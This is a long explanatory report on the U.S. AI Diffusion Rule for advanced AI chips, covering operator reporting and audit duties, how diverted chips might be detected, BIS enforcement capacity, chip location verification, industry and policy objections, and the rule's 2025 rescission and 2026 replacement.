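BIS estimated that the whole AI Diffusion Rule would add 800 submissions to its existing paperwork. It expected an application through its online system to take 29.6 minutes, a submission under a license exception 1.5 hours on average, an export declaration 3 minutes, and keeping a record less than 1 minute. It did not divide the 800 among these categories. They would have taken about 395 hours in total if all were online applications, or 1,200 hours if all were submissions under license exceptions.

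BIS did not estimate the time for chip accounts separately. A large cloud company would have had to collect figures from every subsidiary and data center outside the countries of concern, which would have taken far longer than 29.6 minutes, at least the first time. The omission could also have caused a legal problem, because under the Paperwork Reduction Act an agency cannot penalize anyone for ignoring a request for information that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS may have meant one of its existing numbers to cover the accounts, but an operator could have disputed that.

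### Records and breach reports

Paragraph 11 required operators to keep all records connected with their duties for five years and produce them whenever BIS asked. They also had to notify BIS "if, at any time, any requirements have not been met." The paragraph set no deadline for this notice and promised no leniency to operators that reported themselves, so an operator that had made a small mistake might have preferred to fix it without telling BIS.

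The 30-day deadline for reporting theft, loss or tampering was part of the plan for protecting shipments in paragraph 16. It clearly applied to a theft from a truck on the way to the data center, but less clearly to a theft from the data center a year later. An operator could have treated the later theft as an ordinary breach, which had no fixed reporting deadline.

### How BIS would have learned of a missing rack

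Suppose a national VEU in Malaysia had 40,000 H100s, and one rack disappeared on February 10. The rack held four servers with eight chips each, so 32 chips were missing. The table shows what would have happened if the operator was honest, and what would have happened if a manager had secretly sold the rack.

| Date | Honest operator | Dishonest operator |
|---|---|---|
| February 1 | Reports 40,000 chips | Reports 40,000 chips |
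| February 10 | Sees four servers go offline and finds the rack gone | Sells the rack and changes the inventory |
| March 12 | Has notified BIS, if it follows the 30-day deadline | Has sent nothing |
| August 1 | Reports 39,968 chips and 32 lost | Reports 40,000 chips, or 32 failures |

The operator's staff would probably have noticed first, because data centers monitor their servers constantly. But servers often go offline for repairs, so the staff might have needed time to realize that the rack had left the building. If the operator sent no separate notice, BIS would have learned of the loss from the August account, 172 days after it happened.

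By then the chips could have been in use in another country for months. The notice would still have let BIS ask for access logs, camera recordings and the chips' serial numbers, and begin an investigation.

If the operator lied, the account would have given BIS no reason for suspicion. Reporting the 32 chips as broken would have been particularly easy. If 1 percent of all the chips in the account failed in six months, it would have listed about 400 failures, and 32 more would not have stood out. Paragraph 17 required verifiable procedures, so BIS could have asked for proof of disposal, but it would first have needed a reason to ask.

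The outside assessor who visited each year might have found the discrepancy, since the NIST standard includes an inventory of equipment. But the operator paid the assessor, whose job was to test security controls, not to count every chip. An employee could also have told BIS. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to Senator Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).

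### What inspectors could have found

BIS could have discovered the lie by visiting the data center and looking for particular chips. Paragraph 11 required operators to cooperate with audits of their records and facilities. It did not specify how often audits would happen, how much notice operators would get or whether inspectors would count the chips.

Inspectors who checked only a sample of racks would have been much more likely to detect a large diversion of chips than a small one. The Malaysian site would have had 1,250 racks. If the operator had sold one of them, inspectors who checked 50 at random would have had a 4 percent chance of discovering it. If the operator had diverted 125, a tenth of the total, inspectors who checked only 29 at random would have had about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

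These figures assume that the operator could not borrow servers from another site before the visit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, raises this problem about a bill that would allow "periodic" audits, and argues that inspectors must arrive at random times or with very little notice. Checking serial numbers would also help, because a borrowed server would have the wrong number. Inspectors would still have needed permission to enter the country, which China's government had withheld in the program's early years.

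### How many inspectors BIS had

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. An end-use check tests whether a foreign buyer is suitable or is using an item as promised. BIS made 54 before shipment and 1,786 afterward. Officers posted at U.S. embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of the checks. The checks covered all the goods that BIS controls, so data centers would have competed for attention with buyers of machine tools, aircraft parts and chemicals.

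BIS had about 11 officers abroad in September 2024, according to its head of export enforcement, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says* (2024). If that number stayed the same through fiscal 2025, each officer averaged nearly 150 checks, or about three a week. At that pace, officers have time to visit an office or look at a machine, but not to audit a large data center.

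BIS has since expanded. According to congressional testimony by its head, Kessler (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026), it had 25 enforcement officials overseas by July 2026 and was asking Congress for money to raise that number to 65. The request would also have increased the whole enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. Kessler said enforcement resources were "spread too thin."

BIS did not publish a forecast of how many data centers it would have to monitor. Suppose it had approved ten universal VEUs with 20 sites each and 20 national VEUs with two sites each, or 240 sites in all. Visiting each site once a year would have added only 13 percent to the number of checks in fiscal 2025.

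Counting the chips would have been much harder. A site with 40,000 H100s has 5,000 servers, so an inspector who needed one minute to find and read each server's serial number would have taken 83 hours. Doing this at all 240 sites would have taken 20,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 11 officers, roughly as many as BIS had abroad when the rule came out. Many sites would have been smaller, and inspectors could have checked samples or used software, but BIS could not have counted every chip without giving up much of its other work.

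### Loss of status and other penalties

Paragraph 19 allowed BIS to withdraw an operator's status in one country or worldwide, deny the operator chip allocations or export licenses, and impose other penalties under U.S. law. A universal VEU could therefore have lost its permission for Brazil but kept it for India. Paragraph 19 did not require an operator that lost its status to return or switch off the chips it already had.

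For small violations, the fines would have been low. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, BIS's enforcement chief testified that the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher (Peters, 2026). At $25,000 per chip, the missing rack was worth $800,000, so the maximum fine for selling it would have been $1.6 million, which is small compared with the $1 billion cost of the operator's chips. Peters argued that current fines are too low to deter violations and contrasted them with fines for arms exports, which can reach about $1.2 million per transaction regardless of its value.

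Criminal law adds the threat of prison, with sentences of up to 20 years in a server-smuggling case that prosecutors brought in 2026. But prosecutors must find the people responsible and bring them to the United States, which may be difficult if those people work for a foreign operator.

Most operators would have worried more about losing their status than about a fine, because they would have had to fall back on individual licenses and the much smaller country quotas. BIS could have withdrawn the status without a foreign court's help. But withdrawing it from a large company over 32 chips would have harmed the company's customers and U.S. suppliers, so BIS might have hesitated. Refusing the company's next allocation would have been a milder option.

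### How a chip can prove its location

Device-level tracking gives the government or the chipmaker evidence from the chip itself. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) divides the methods into three types. Asset-reported methods use a position the device supplies, for example from satellite signals. Topology-based methods infer the position from the network the device connects to. Delay-based methods measure how long the device takes to answer a message.

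A secure version of the delay method works in three steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and the time, which limits how far away the chip can be.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive faster than signals can travel. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, so even over a direct optical fiber, a chip in Beijing would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. If the server required a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip would fail the check. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated delay-based verification on H100s.

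Like a simple ping test, this method could miss a short move across a border. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, and its failure to respond would not prove smuggling, because a chip that was broken, in storage or under repair would also fail to respond. If someone extracted the secret key, another device in Singapore could respond in the chip's place.

Opponents also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares compulsory tracking to the Clipper chip, a U.S. government encryption device of the 1990s that had a backdoor for officials and proved to have a serious flaw. It also argues that location checks would be unreliable at scale. The comparison is imperfect because a chip can prove its location without revealing a user's data. But any new firmware can contain mistakes, and a flaw in a popular chip would affect many data centers at once. In reply to fears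 of a remote off switch, CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a provision saying that the bill does not require kill switches or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area).

### What each method catches

| Problem | Operator's account | Inspection | Location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip moved to a distant country | Only if the operator reports it | Yes, if inspectors look for that chip | Yes, or the chip stops answering |
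| Chip moved across town | Only if the operator reports it | Yes, if inspectors look for that chip | Usually not |
| False account | No | Yes, if the sample is large enough | Partly, if too few chips answer |
| Forbidden customer using a correctly located chip | No | Perhaps, from customer records | No |

In the example of the missing rack, location checks could have alerted BIS within a day or so instead of months, even if the operator lied, because 32 chips would have stopped responding or responded from too far away. BIS would still have needed the operator's explanation to distinguish a theft from a power cut.

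If a military contractor rented the rack under a false name, however, the chips would have stayed in place and passed every location check, and the chip account would have been correct. BIS would have had to rely on the operator's customer checks and usage logs, or on its own intelligence.

The two approaches also overlap, because the AI Diffusion Rule regulated the conduct of companies but also relied on counting chips in several places. Besides using the operators' accounts, BIS planned to add up the computing power it licensed to each country. Companies that used the manufacturing exception had to update their records of controlled items entering and leaving each facility at least every six months. National VEU applicants had to describe how they could verify that chips were still in the approved country.

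The Chip Security Act, the main bill on chip tracking, would let the government choose among facility inspections, company attestations and location pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Chips would therefore not necessarily have to send signals. If the Commerce Department chose attestations, they would resemble the accounts VEUs give of their own chips. Signals would improve on those accounts by giving BIS evidence about individual chips that did not come only from their owners.

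Tracking would also require government staff. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, as ordered reported by the House Committee on Foreign Affairs* (2026), projects that the bill would require ten more BIS employees and cost $12 million through 2031. The estimate covers work on regulations, licenses, unlicensed exporters and reports, but does not mention inspectors to visit a data center when its chips stop responding.

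### Location verification in law and in products

As of early December 2026, U.S. law does not require location verification. The *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025), as first introduced, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require it, while the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 allows a year. Congress may add the bill to the annual defense act, and on December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for including a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). NBC News reported that Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had developed technology that could meet some of the requirements. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still called the bill's mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative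 Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia had told him privately that it could implement them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

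## Objections, replies and the rescission announced in May 2025

Critics began attacking the AI Diffusion Rule in December 2024, before BIS published it. Most objected to the quotas and the ranking of countries, which would have limited sales even to an operator with perfect security, though some objected to the duties of approved operators, such as the security standard and the audits. BIS could have kept the duties and dropped the quotas, as Microsoft proposed.

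BIS accepted comments until May 15, 2025, the day exporters had to start complying with most of the rule. Two days later, the docket held 67 comments. One submission, MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), is dated May 14, the day after the government announced it would abandon the rule.

Companies on both sides had money at stake. Nvidia earned more from chips sold abroad than in the United States, and it lobbied against the rule alongside Microsoft and Oracle, according to Fortune (2025). The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule. It also wrote in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that American AI labs could not get enough computing power. Limits on foreign buyers might therefore have left more for Anthropic.

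The Biden administration wanted other countries to use American AI without hosting the largest clusters. The White House said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia blasts Biden's new AI restrictions as 'misguided'*). The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) described the rule as a compromise in which the government would control the most powerful systems, promote ordinary exports, and use chips as leverage over countries that had not aligned with either Washington or Beijing.

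### The cost of the operator duties

Oracle, a U.S. cloud company, criticized the operator duties at length. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, its executive vice president, Glueck (2025), argued that thousands of commercial data centers did not meet FedRAMP High, the federal security standard for cloud services, and had no reason to. He expected the audits, staffing rules and access controls to "fundamentally change the economics of data center deployment." He also asked what would happen to cloud equipment that banks and other regulated customers keep in their own buildings.

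If Oracle had used VEU status to install its own chips in a Brazilian bank's building, the bank would probably have had to certify the guards, alarms and walls. Few banks would rebuild a server room to comply. However, Oracle could have supplied a small installation under an individual license, and BIS presumed approval for U.S. companies. The VEU requirements were better suited to large data centers, where an assessment cost very little compared with the chips.

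In a second essay, *America Last*, Glueck (2025) claimed that no data center abroad could comply. One FedRAMP High control, SA-9(5), requires data centers to be in the United States or somewhere under U.S. jurisdiction. Read literally, this control would have excluded every foreign site and made a status meant for such sites useless. BIS had required security "consistent with" FedRAMP High, so it could have told assessors to ignore the location control. But it had not done so, and an operator planning a billion-dollar project would have wanted that exemption in writing.

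Glueck also argued that most cloud chips posed no threat, because the provider knows where they are and how customers use them. He described chips that serve a hospital system or a bank as "on rails," meaning nobody could divert them to another purpose. His argument is fair regarding theft from a large American cloud company, but weaker regarding how the chips are used, because a provider can assign the same chips to a different customer the next day and often can't see what that customer's software does.

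Critics and supporters agreed that BIS had too few staff to run the system. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) doubted that BIS could do so while the government was cutting its workforce. Anthropic and Microsoft both asked for more resources for BIS. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, supported the rule's aims in *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) but urged the government to match any revised version to its enforcement capacity.

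### Quotas and lost sales

Five trade associations, including the Information Technology Industry Council, wrote to the White House on December 20, 2024. Their letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), predicted that country quotas would push buyers in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East toward Chinese suppliers. It also argued that exporters would have to add up worldwide sales, including those of foreign competitors, to know whether a quota was full.

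TechNet, a trade group that had signed the earlier letter, repeated the point about sales data in its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), two months after BIS published the rule. The point was mostly wrong by then, because BIS itself would have tracked each country's quota and buyers who used the small-order exception would have certified their own totals.

The Semiconductor Industry Association made more specific criticisms of the quotas:

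- Companies would apply early and ask for more chips than they needed, partly to keep competitors out.
- A chip that replaced a broken one could count against the quota, even though the country's computing power had not grown.
- India and Luxembourg had the same allocation. At about 50,000 H100s each, that was one chip for roughly every 29,000 people in India and every 13 in Luxembourg.
- Unfinished chips could count several times as they moved between factories. In the association's example, chips with a real capacity of 0.9 million TPP used up 2.7 million TPP of quota across several countries.

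The objection about India was strong, and even supporters of the rule's structure shared it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that 50,000 H100s would cover much of the commercial use in most countries but that India would soon need more. The double counting was probably less serious, because the manufacturing exception would have covered much of the traffic between factories and BIS planned to count only the computing power it licensed. The association also warned that one large cloud company could use up a country's whole allocation. The preamble exempted American companies from the allocation, so none of them could have used it up if BIS had followed the preamble.

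Some claims about lost sales were exaggerated. Glueck wrote that the rule would shrink the global market for U.S. chip companies by 80 percent. But the rule set no limit on sales within the United States, where Microsoft said in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* that it would spend more than half of its $80 billion AI infrastructure budget that year. Nvidia complained that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers, but gaming chips had their own license exception.

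Microsoft made the more modest argument that customers in countries such as Poland and India would hesitate to sign up if they feared it could not supply them in later years. The quotas could therefore have reduced Microsoft's sales long before it reached them. The 50 percent limit on chips abroad would not have affected Microsoft, because it expected to keep most of its computing power in the United States.

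In the short run, the quotas would probably have changed who bought the chips more than how many Nvidia sold. Anthropic described a shortage of chips in April 2025, and CNAS wrote in 2026 that chip production had become "a binding constraint" on the growth of computing power. During a shortage, Nvidia can sell a chip in Texas if it can't sell it in Malaysia. Nvidia would have lost sales later, if supply had caught up and customers in the middle group had already built their systems around another company's chips.

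Supporters of the rule worried more that the small-order exception was too generous. A smuggler could set up many unrelated companies and order up to 1,700 H100s a year through each. Anthropic wanted a lower limit. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested about 300 H100s, doubling each year for three years to 2,400. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that a fixed limit would become too strict as chips improved. Some of its members' products had become almost four times as powerful in two years, and at that rate an allowance of 1,700 chips would shrink to about 425 of the newer ones.

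### Whether Chinese suppliers could have filled the gap

The argument that quotas would help China depended on whether Chinese companies had chips to sell. Microsoft compared the situation to 5G mobile networks, where Chinese companies had expanded rapidly. *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024), by an Oracle executive, argued that a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

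Huawei's chips could replace Nvidia's up to a point. Anthropic compared Nvidia's GB200 with the Ascend 910C, then the newest chip in Huawei's series. By its figures, the GB200 performs 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 1,200 watts, and the 910C performs 780 trillion at 750 watts. Matching one GB200 would take 3.2 of the Huawei chips and about twice the electricity. A country with cheap power might accept that, but it would still have to find the chips and adapt its software to them.

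Huawei was having trouble making enough chips. Anthropic cited an estimate that only 20 percent of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips were free of defects when produced. At the speeds above, a buyer would have needed about 63,000 of the 910C to match the 50,000 H100s in one country's default allocation. Huawei would have had to supply them while Chinese AI companies, which had struggled to get enough Nvidia chips, were also looking for chips.

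The situation had not changed completely by mid-2026. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favors strict controls, examined Chinese military procurement documents and reported that the military was using more Huawei processors but still buying Nvidia chips. It attributed the Nvidia purchases to a lack of high-end domestic alternatives (FDD, 2026). If the Chinese military could not meet its needs with Chinese chips, Huawei probably had few of its best ones to spare for Brazil or India. But this evidence is indirect, since the military may also have preferred Nvidia for its software.

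The critics had a better case over the longer term. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argued that scarcity gives China more reason to invest in its own chips and that Huawei had made "enormous strides." That article concerned sales to China, but having guaranteed foreign customers would have given China even more reason to invest. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* expected middle-group countries to drift slowly away from the United States instead of breaking with it suddenly. It also pointed out that the rule left published models uncontrolled, which gave these countries a reason to adopt open models, including those from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

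Both sides cited DeepSeek. Glueck pointed to early reports that it had built a competitive model with weaker chips, which suggested that controls would fail. Anthropic replied that DeepSeek had acquired 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the controls applied to them, and quoted DeepSeek's founder as saying that the embargo on high-end chips was the company's main constraint. Anthropic's account fits better with continued Chinese demand for Nvidia chips. But DeepSeek's success also showed that a developer outside the United States did not need the largest cluster to build a model that others wanted to use.

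On the evidence from 2025 and 2026, Chinese suppliers could not have replaced American chips in large numbers during the first two years of the quotas. They could have won smaller projects and rented out computing power through their own clouds, as Alibaba and Huawei were already trying to do. The critics' argument would have become stronger the longer the quotas stayed below demand.

### Advantages for large U.S. cloud companies

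The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote that universal VEU status appeared "designed to create a global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies, at the expense of smaller American ones. Nvidia accused the government of trying to "rig market outcomes." Companies of any size from the United States or a listed ally could apply for the status, but the percentage quotas favored large companies.

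Under the 7 percent limit, a U.S. cloud company with 20,000 H100s could have put only 1,400 of them in any one middle-group country. That is fewer than the 1,700 that a buyer could order in a single year without approval under the small-order exception. A company with a million chips could have put 70,000 in the same country. The smaller company would also have had to spread the fixed costs of security plans and outside assessments over far fewer chips.

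A national VEU, however, could have installed more chips in one country than most universal VEUs could, so the rule did not give large American companies every advantage. Being headquartered in the United States mainly gave them a simpler procedure.

Not all of the large cloud companies welcomed this treatment. Glueck wrote that the rule's proponents in government claimed to be protecting these companies from global competition, but that Oracle wanted the government "to get out of the way." He argued that the limits of 25 percent for the whole middle group and 7 percent per country effectively reduced 143 countries to three and a half. He misread the limits. Dividing 25 by 7 gives the minimum number of countries a company needed to use its full quota, and it could have served more, for example by putting 1 percent in each of 25 countries.

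Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy supported the 25 percent limit but saw little security benefit in the 7 percent one, given the other safeguards. They wanted companies to decide how to distribute their chips among these countries. That would have helped small cloud companies in particular, since one with 20,000 H100s could have put 5,000 in a single country.

Anthropic saw the preference for American companies as a benefit. It warned that foreign governments would offer subsidies and energy to attract AI data centers, and that the United States could depend on foreign computing as it already depended on foreign factories for most advanced chips. The quotas would have kept more data-center construction in the United States and under American control. Whether the quotas were anticompetitive or sensible industrial policy therefore depended partly on whether one trusted the large U.S. cloud companies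 to serve the national interest.

### Allies in the middle group

The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17 of the European Union's 27 members that the rule placed in the middle group. Two European commissioners objected the day BIS released the rule. In the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, they wrote that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk," and should be able to buy American AI chips without limits.

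DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association, argued in its comment that dividing EU members into tiers would damage the EU's single market, in which companies are supposed to operate freely across borders. The headquarters test made this problem worse, because a Polish company could not have used the exception for allies even for a data center in Germany. DIGITALEUROPE asked BIS to treat all EU members as top-tier allies.

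The country ranking was also hard to explain. Glueck reported that a leaked draft had put Poland and Switzerland among the favored countries, but the final rule dropped both. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that BIS had ignored its own list of low-risk countries and had put more than twenty NATO members in the middle group. The correct number was 19, more than half of the alliance's 32 members.

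BIS did not publish an assessment of each country against its criteria, so Poland could not tell what it had to improve. The rule allowed a government to negotiate a larger quota but did not describe how to join the top group. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted a clearer path into that group and would have added Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole EU to it. Anthropic also suggested letting countries with strong controls move up.

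The immediate practical harm to most European countries was probably small. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Polish Institute of International Affairs expected no noticeable short-term effect on Poland, though it feared for the country's ability to develop advanced models later. The political harm did not depend on anyone reaching a quota, because a government that was buying American weapons and hosting American troops had learned that Washington considered it less trustworthy than its neighbors.

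The best argument for including so many countries was that smuggling shifts to places without controls. The United States extended its controls to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted that controls on Southeast Asia would push it elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America. In November 2026, BIS imposed a license requirement on four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, citing diversion. This pattern supports a broad license requirement but does not explain why Poland had a quota and Spain did not.

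### A late rule without consultation

BIS issued the rule in the last week of the Biden administration as an interim final rule, which becomes law before the public comments. Nvidia said officials had drafted it "in secret." Trade associations complained in NFTC's *Association Letter on Export Controls to POTUS* (2025) that BIS had neither published a proposal nor consulted industry and academia. The five associations added in their December letter that officials had classified the rule as not economically significant, even though the threshold was $200 million and the AI industry was worth many times that.

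BIS probably had no legal duty to publish a proposal first, because Congress exempted export-control rules from the usual notice-and-comment procedure. There is also a practical reason to act without notice, since buyers who learn of a coming restriction can stockpile chips before it applies. Anthropic reported that Chinese companies had placed $16 billion in orders for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, before the Trump administration restricted it in April 2025.

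But BIS gave most companies 120 days to comply, so it had already accepted the risk of stockpiling. It could have used part of 2024 to consult on the general design without announcing exact thresholds. This might have exposed the contradiction about FedRAMP's location requirement and the problems with the headquarters tests before they entered the regulations. Consultation would have been less useful on the quotas, since Nvidia and Oracle opposed them in principle.

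The timing also left the rule without defenders in government. The officials who wrote it had a week to explain it before leaving office, and their successors, from the other party, had to decide whether to enforce it against the wishes of several large American companies. In April 2025, members of Congress urged the new commerce secretary to withdraw the rule or change its basic structure (Office of Rep. McCormick, *Letter to Sec Lutnick re Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

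The Trump administration later used the same procedure for its remote-access rule of November 2026, which took effect on the day of publication, with 60 days for comments afterward. It was fair to criticize the January 2025 rule for haste and secrecy, but those criticisms did not show that its contents were wrong.

### Why the quotas drew more opposition than the duties

Microsoft asked the government to remove the rule's quotas and second tier but keep its security standards and restrictions on use. It said the rule was right to set "strict requirements" for data-center operators because they would help prevent chip diversion and keep adversaries from using advanced AI services. TechNet similarly preferred clear security standards to what it called arbitrary limits on computing power.

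Even Oracle objected more to the country quotas than to the burdens of VEU status. In his first essay, Glueck ranked the quotas as the worst idea in the draft and the list of favored countries as the second worst before turning to VEU status. The Semiconductor Industry Association focused its detailed comments on the tiers, the quotas, chip manufacturing and the license exceptions, and did not discuss the guards, security standard or customer checks that Supplement No. 10 required.

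Self-interest explains some of this. Microsoft already sold secure cloud services to the U.S. government and could meet a demanding standard more easily than a small competitor. Chip companies sell to operators and would not have had to carry out most of the operators' duties. Foreign operators had the most to lose from these duties, particularly the rules on their investors, networks and staff, but American companies and their trade associations led the public debate.

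The objections to the quotas and tiers were also better founded than those to the duties. The flaws in the duties were mostly unclear wording and details that BIS could have fixed with guidance, and complying with them cost a large data center little. The quotas and tiers required political judgments about how much computing power India should have or whether Portugal was a trustworthy ally, and BIS had not justified those judgments country by country. Supporters defended the general aim of keeping the largest clusters in the United States, but several wanted to change the country lists and the quota numbers.

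Microsoft's proposal to keep security duties but drop quotas would have allowed an approved operator in the Gulf to build a cluster larger than any in the United States, as long as it was secure. CNAS therefore wanted to keep limits for countries that could overtake the United States, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. If the government weakened the protections for model weights, CNAS also wanted licenses to require providers to check the identity of customers who used enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Combining Microsoft's proposal with these conditions would have met most of the European objections while limiting the countries that supporters worried about most.

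### The announcement of May 13, 2025

Two days before the compliance date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS gave two reasons, writing that the requirements would have stifled innovation and placed heavy burdens on companies, and that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." Sherman's *What Comes After the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes a Commerce Department spokesperson who called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic."

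Both reasons matched the companies' complaints, but BIS did not mention the VEU program or say whether it objected to the security duties themselves. The word "downgrading" was accurate for Poland, India and Brazil, which had been able to buy advanced chips without a license, but less accurate for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had been subject to license requirements since 2023. For those two countries, the rule added quotas but also allowed small orders without a license.

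Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to publish a formal rescission and later a replacement, but gave no timetable for either. On the same day, it issued guidance on Huawei's chips, the training of Chinese AI models and preventing diversion. The law firm Steptoe therefore described the announcement as a change of strategy, not a broad retreat from AI export controls.

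Supporters of the rule had warned against leaving a gap before a replacement took effect. CNAS wrote that even a short pause could "open the floodgates" to stockpiling and smuggling, and Anthropic asked the government to keep the rule in force while revising it. Three days after the announcement, FDD (2025) argued that China's AI sector was still benefiting from diverted components. In 2026, FDD concluded that the new guidance had been less effective because it was not binding.

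Five days before the announcement, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote that returning to the earlier rules would be reasonable for a short time. They worried more that the government might then try to negotiate chip sales country by country. They expected this to require dozens of agreements and thousands of licensing decisions, more than the Commerce and State Departments could handle. The Biden administration had needed months to help arrange a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

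### Eighteen months in the regulations without enforcement

BIS announced the rescission in a press release, which does not change a regulation. The text of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement and the duties for VEUs, therefore stayed in the Export Administration Regulations after May 2025, but BIS declined to enforce it.

Law firms described the situation differently. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* called the announcement an intention to rescind. Baker McKenzie's *BIS begins rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and issues guidance on Huawei ICs* wrote that BIS had "initiated" a rescission but noted that the agency had not said when a replacement would come or what it would contain. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* told clients that the rules from before January 2025 would continue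 to apply.

Kirkland & Ellis gave the most useful practical advice, but it did not match the published text. For example, under the small-order exception in the regulations, a Saudi company with no ties to a country of concern could buy 1,000 H100s in 2025 without a license. The earlier rules required one. A careful seller would still have applied for a license, because BIS had promised not to enforce the new restrictions but had not said it would honor the new exceptions.

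Sellers to other countries faced the opposite problem, because the framework's text required a license for a large shipment to India, for example, while the earlier rules did not. Kessler's instruction protected the seller in practice, but it was addressed to BIS's enforcement officials, not to the Justice Department, which brings criminal cases. A later head of BIS could also have withdrawn it. The risk of punishment was probably small, since a court would be reluctant to penalize a company for relying on a public announcement.

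Non-enforcement also removed most of the reason to seek VEU status. An operator in India or Brazil had no need to accept audits, reports and staff checks when it could buy chips without a license. The status could still have helped operators in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where chip exports had required a license before 2025. But they would have had to apply under rules that BIS had called burdensome and planned to remove.

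The effect on rented computing power was less clear. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* argued that the rescission appeared to have reopened a loophole that let Chinese companies use American chips through cloud providers. But the rule had never closed that loophole in practice, because its restrictions on cloud providers had not taken practical effect. Even if they had, they would have closed it only in part, because they covered only the training of the most advanced models.

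Parts of the rule had codified or reinforced earlier BIS guidance, and companies did not know whether those parts still applied. Morrison Foerster described a "lack of clarity" on this point that lasted until November 2026. A company could treat such a passage as abandoned with the rest of the rule or as BIS's continuing view of older law. The cautious choice was to keep following it, so the rule may have affected some companies' behavior even though nobody enforced it.

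The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) settled the status of most of the rule's text on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after the announcement. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) formally rescinded the worldwide license requirement, stated that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced," and created the new controls on data centers that serve Chinese companies. BIS also removed several license exceptions and the export-control entry for model weights.

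According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the January 2025 rule: the license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS probably needed the second for its new controls on data centers abroad.

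## Operators' duties after the rule: licenses, guidance and the 2026 remote-access rule

After May 2025, BIS stopped trying to put all of an operator's duties into one list and instead spread similar duties across guidance for chip sellers, conditions in individual licenses and, from November 2026, a license requirement that depends on who rents the chips. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, described an arrangement much like the one behind VEU status, in which the government expected data centers to check for risks in exchange for access to controlled chips.

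### Warning signs for chip sellers

On the day it announced the rescission, BIS published 11 warning signs and seven recommended checks for companies that sell AI chips. Many of the signs in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) concern the buyer, which may have no website, give a home address for a large order, refuse to name its parent company, or share an address with a party under U.S. restrictions.

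Two signs concern data centers directly. One is a buyer that cannot confirm its site has enough power, cooling and space for the servers it has ordered. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 5,000 of them need 7 megawatts. A buyer that orders that many for a building with a 1-megawatt connection probably plans to send most of them elsewhere. The other sign is a cloud provider that cannot confirm that its users are headquartered outside China.

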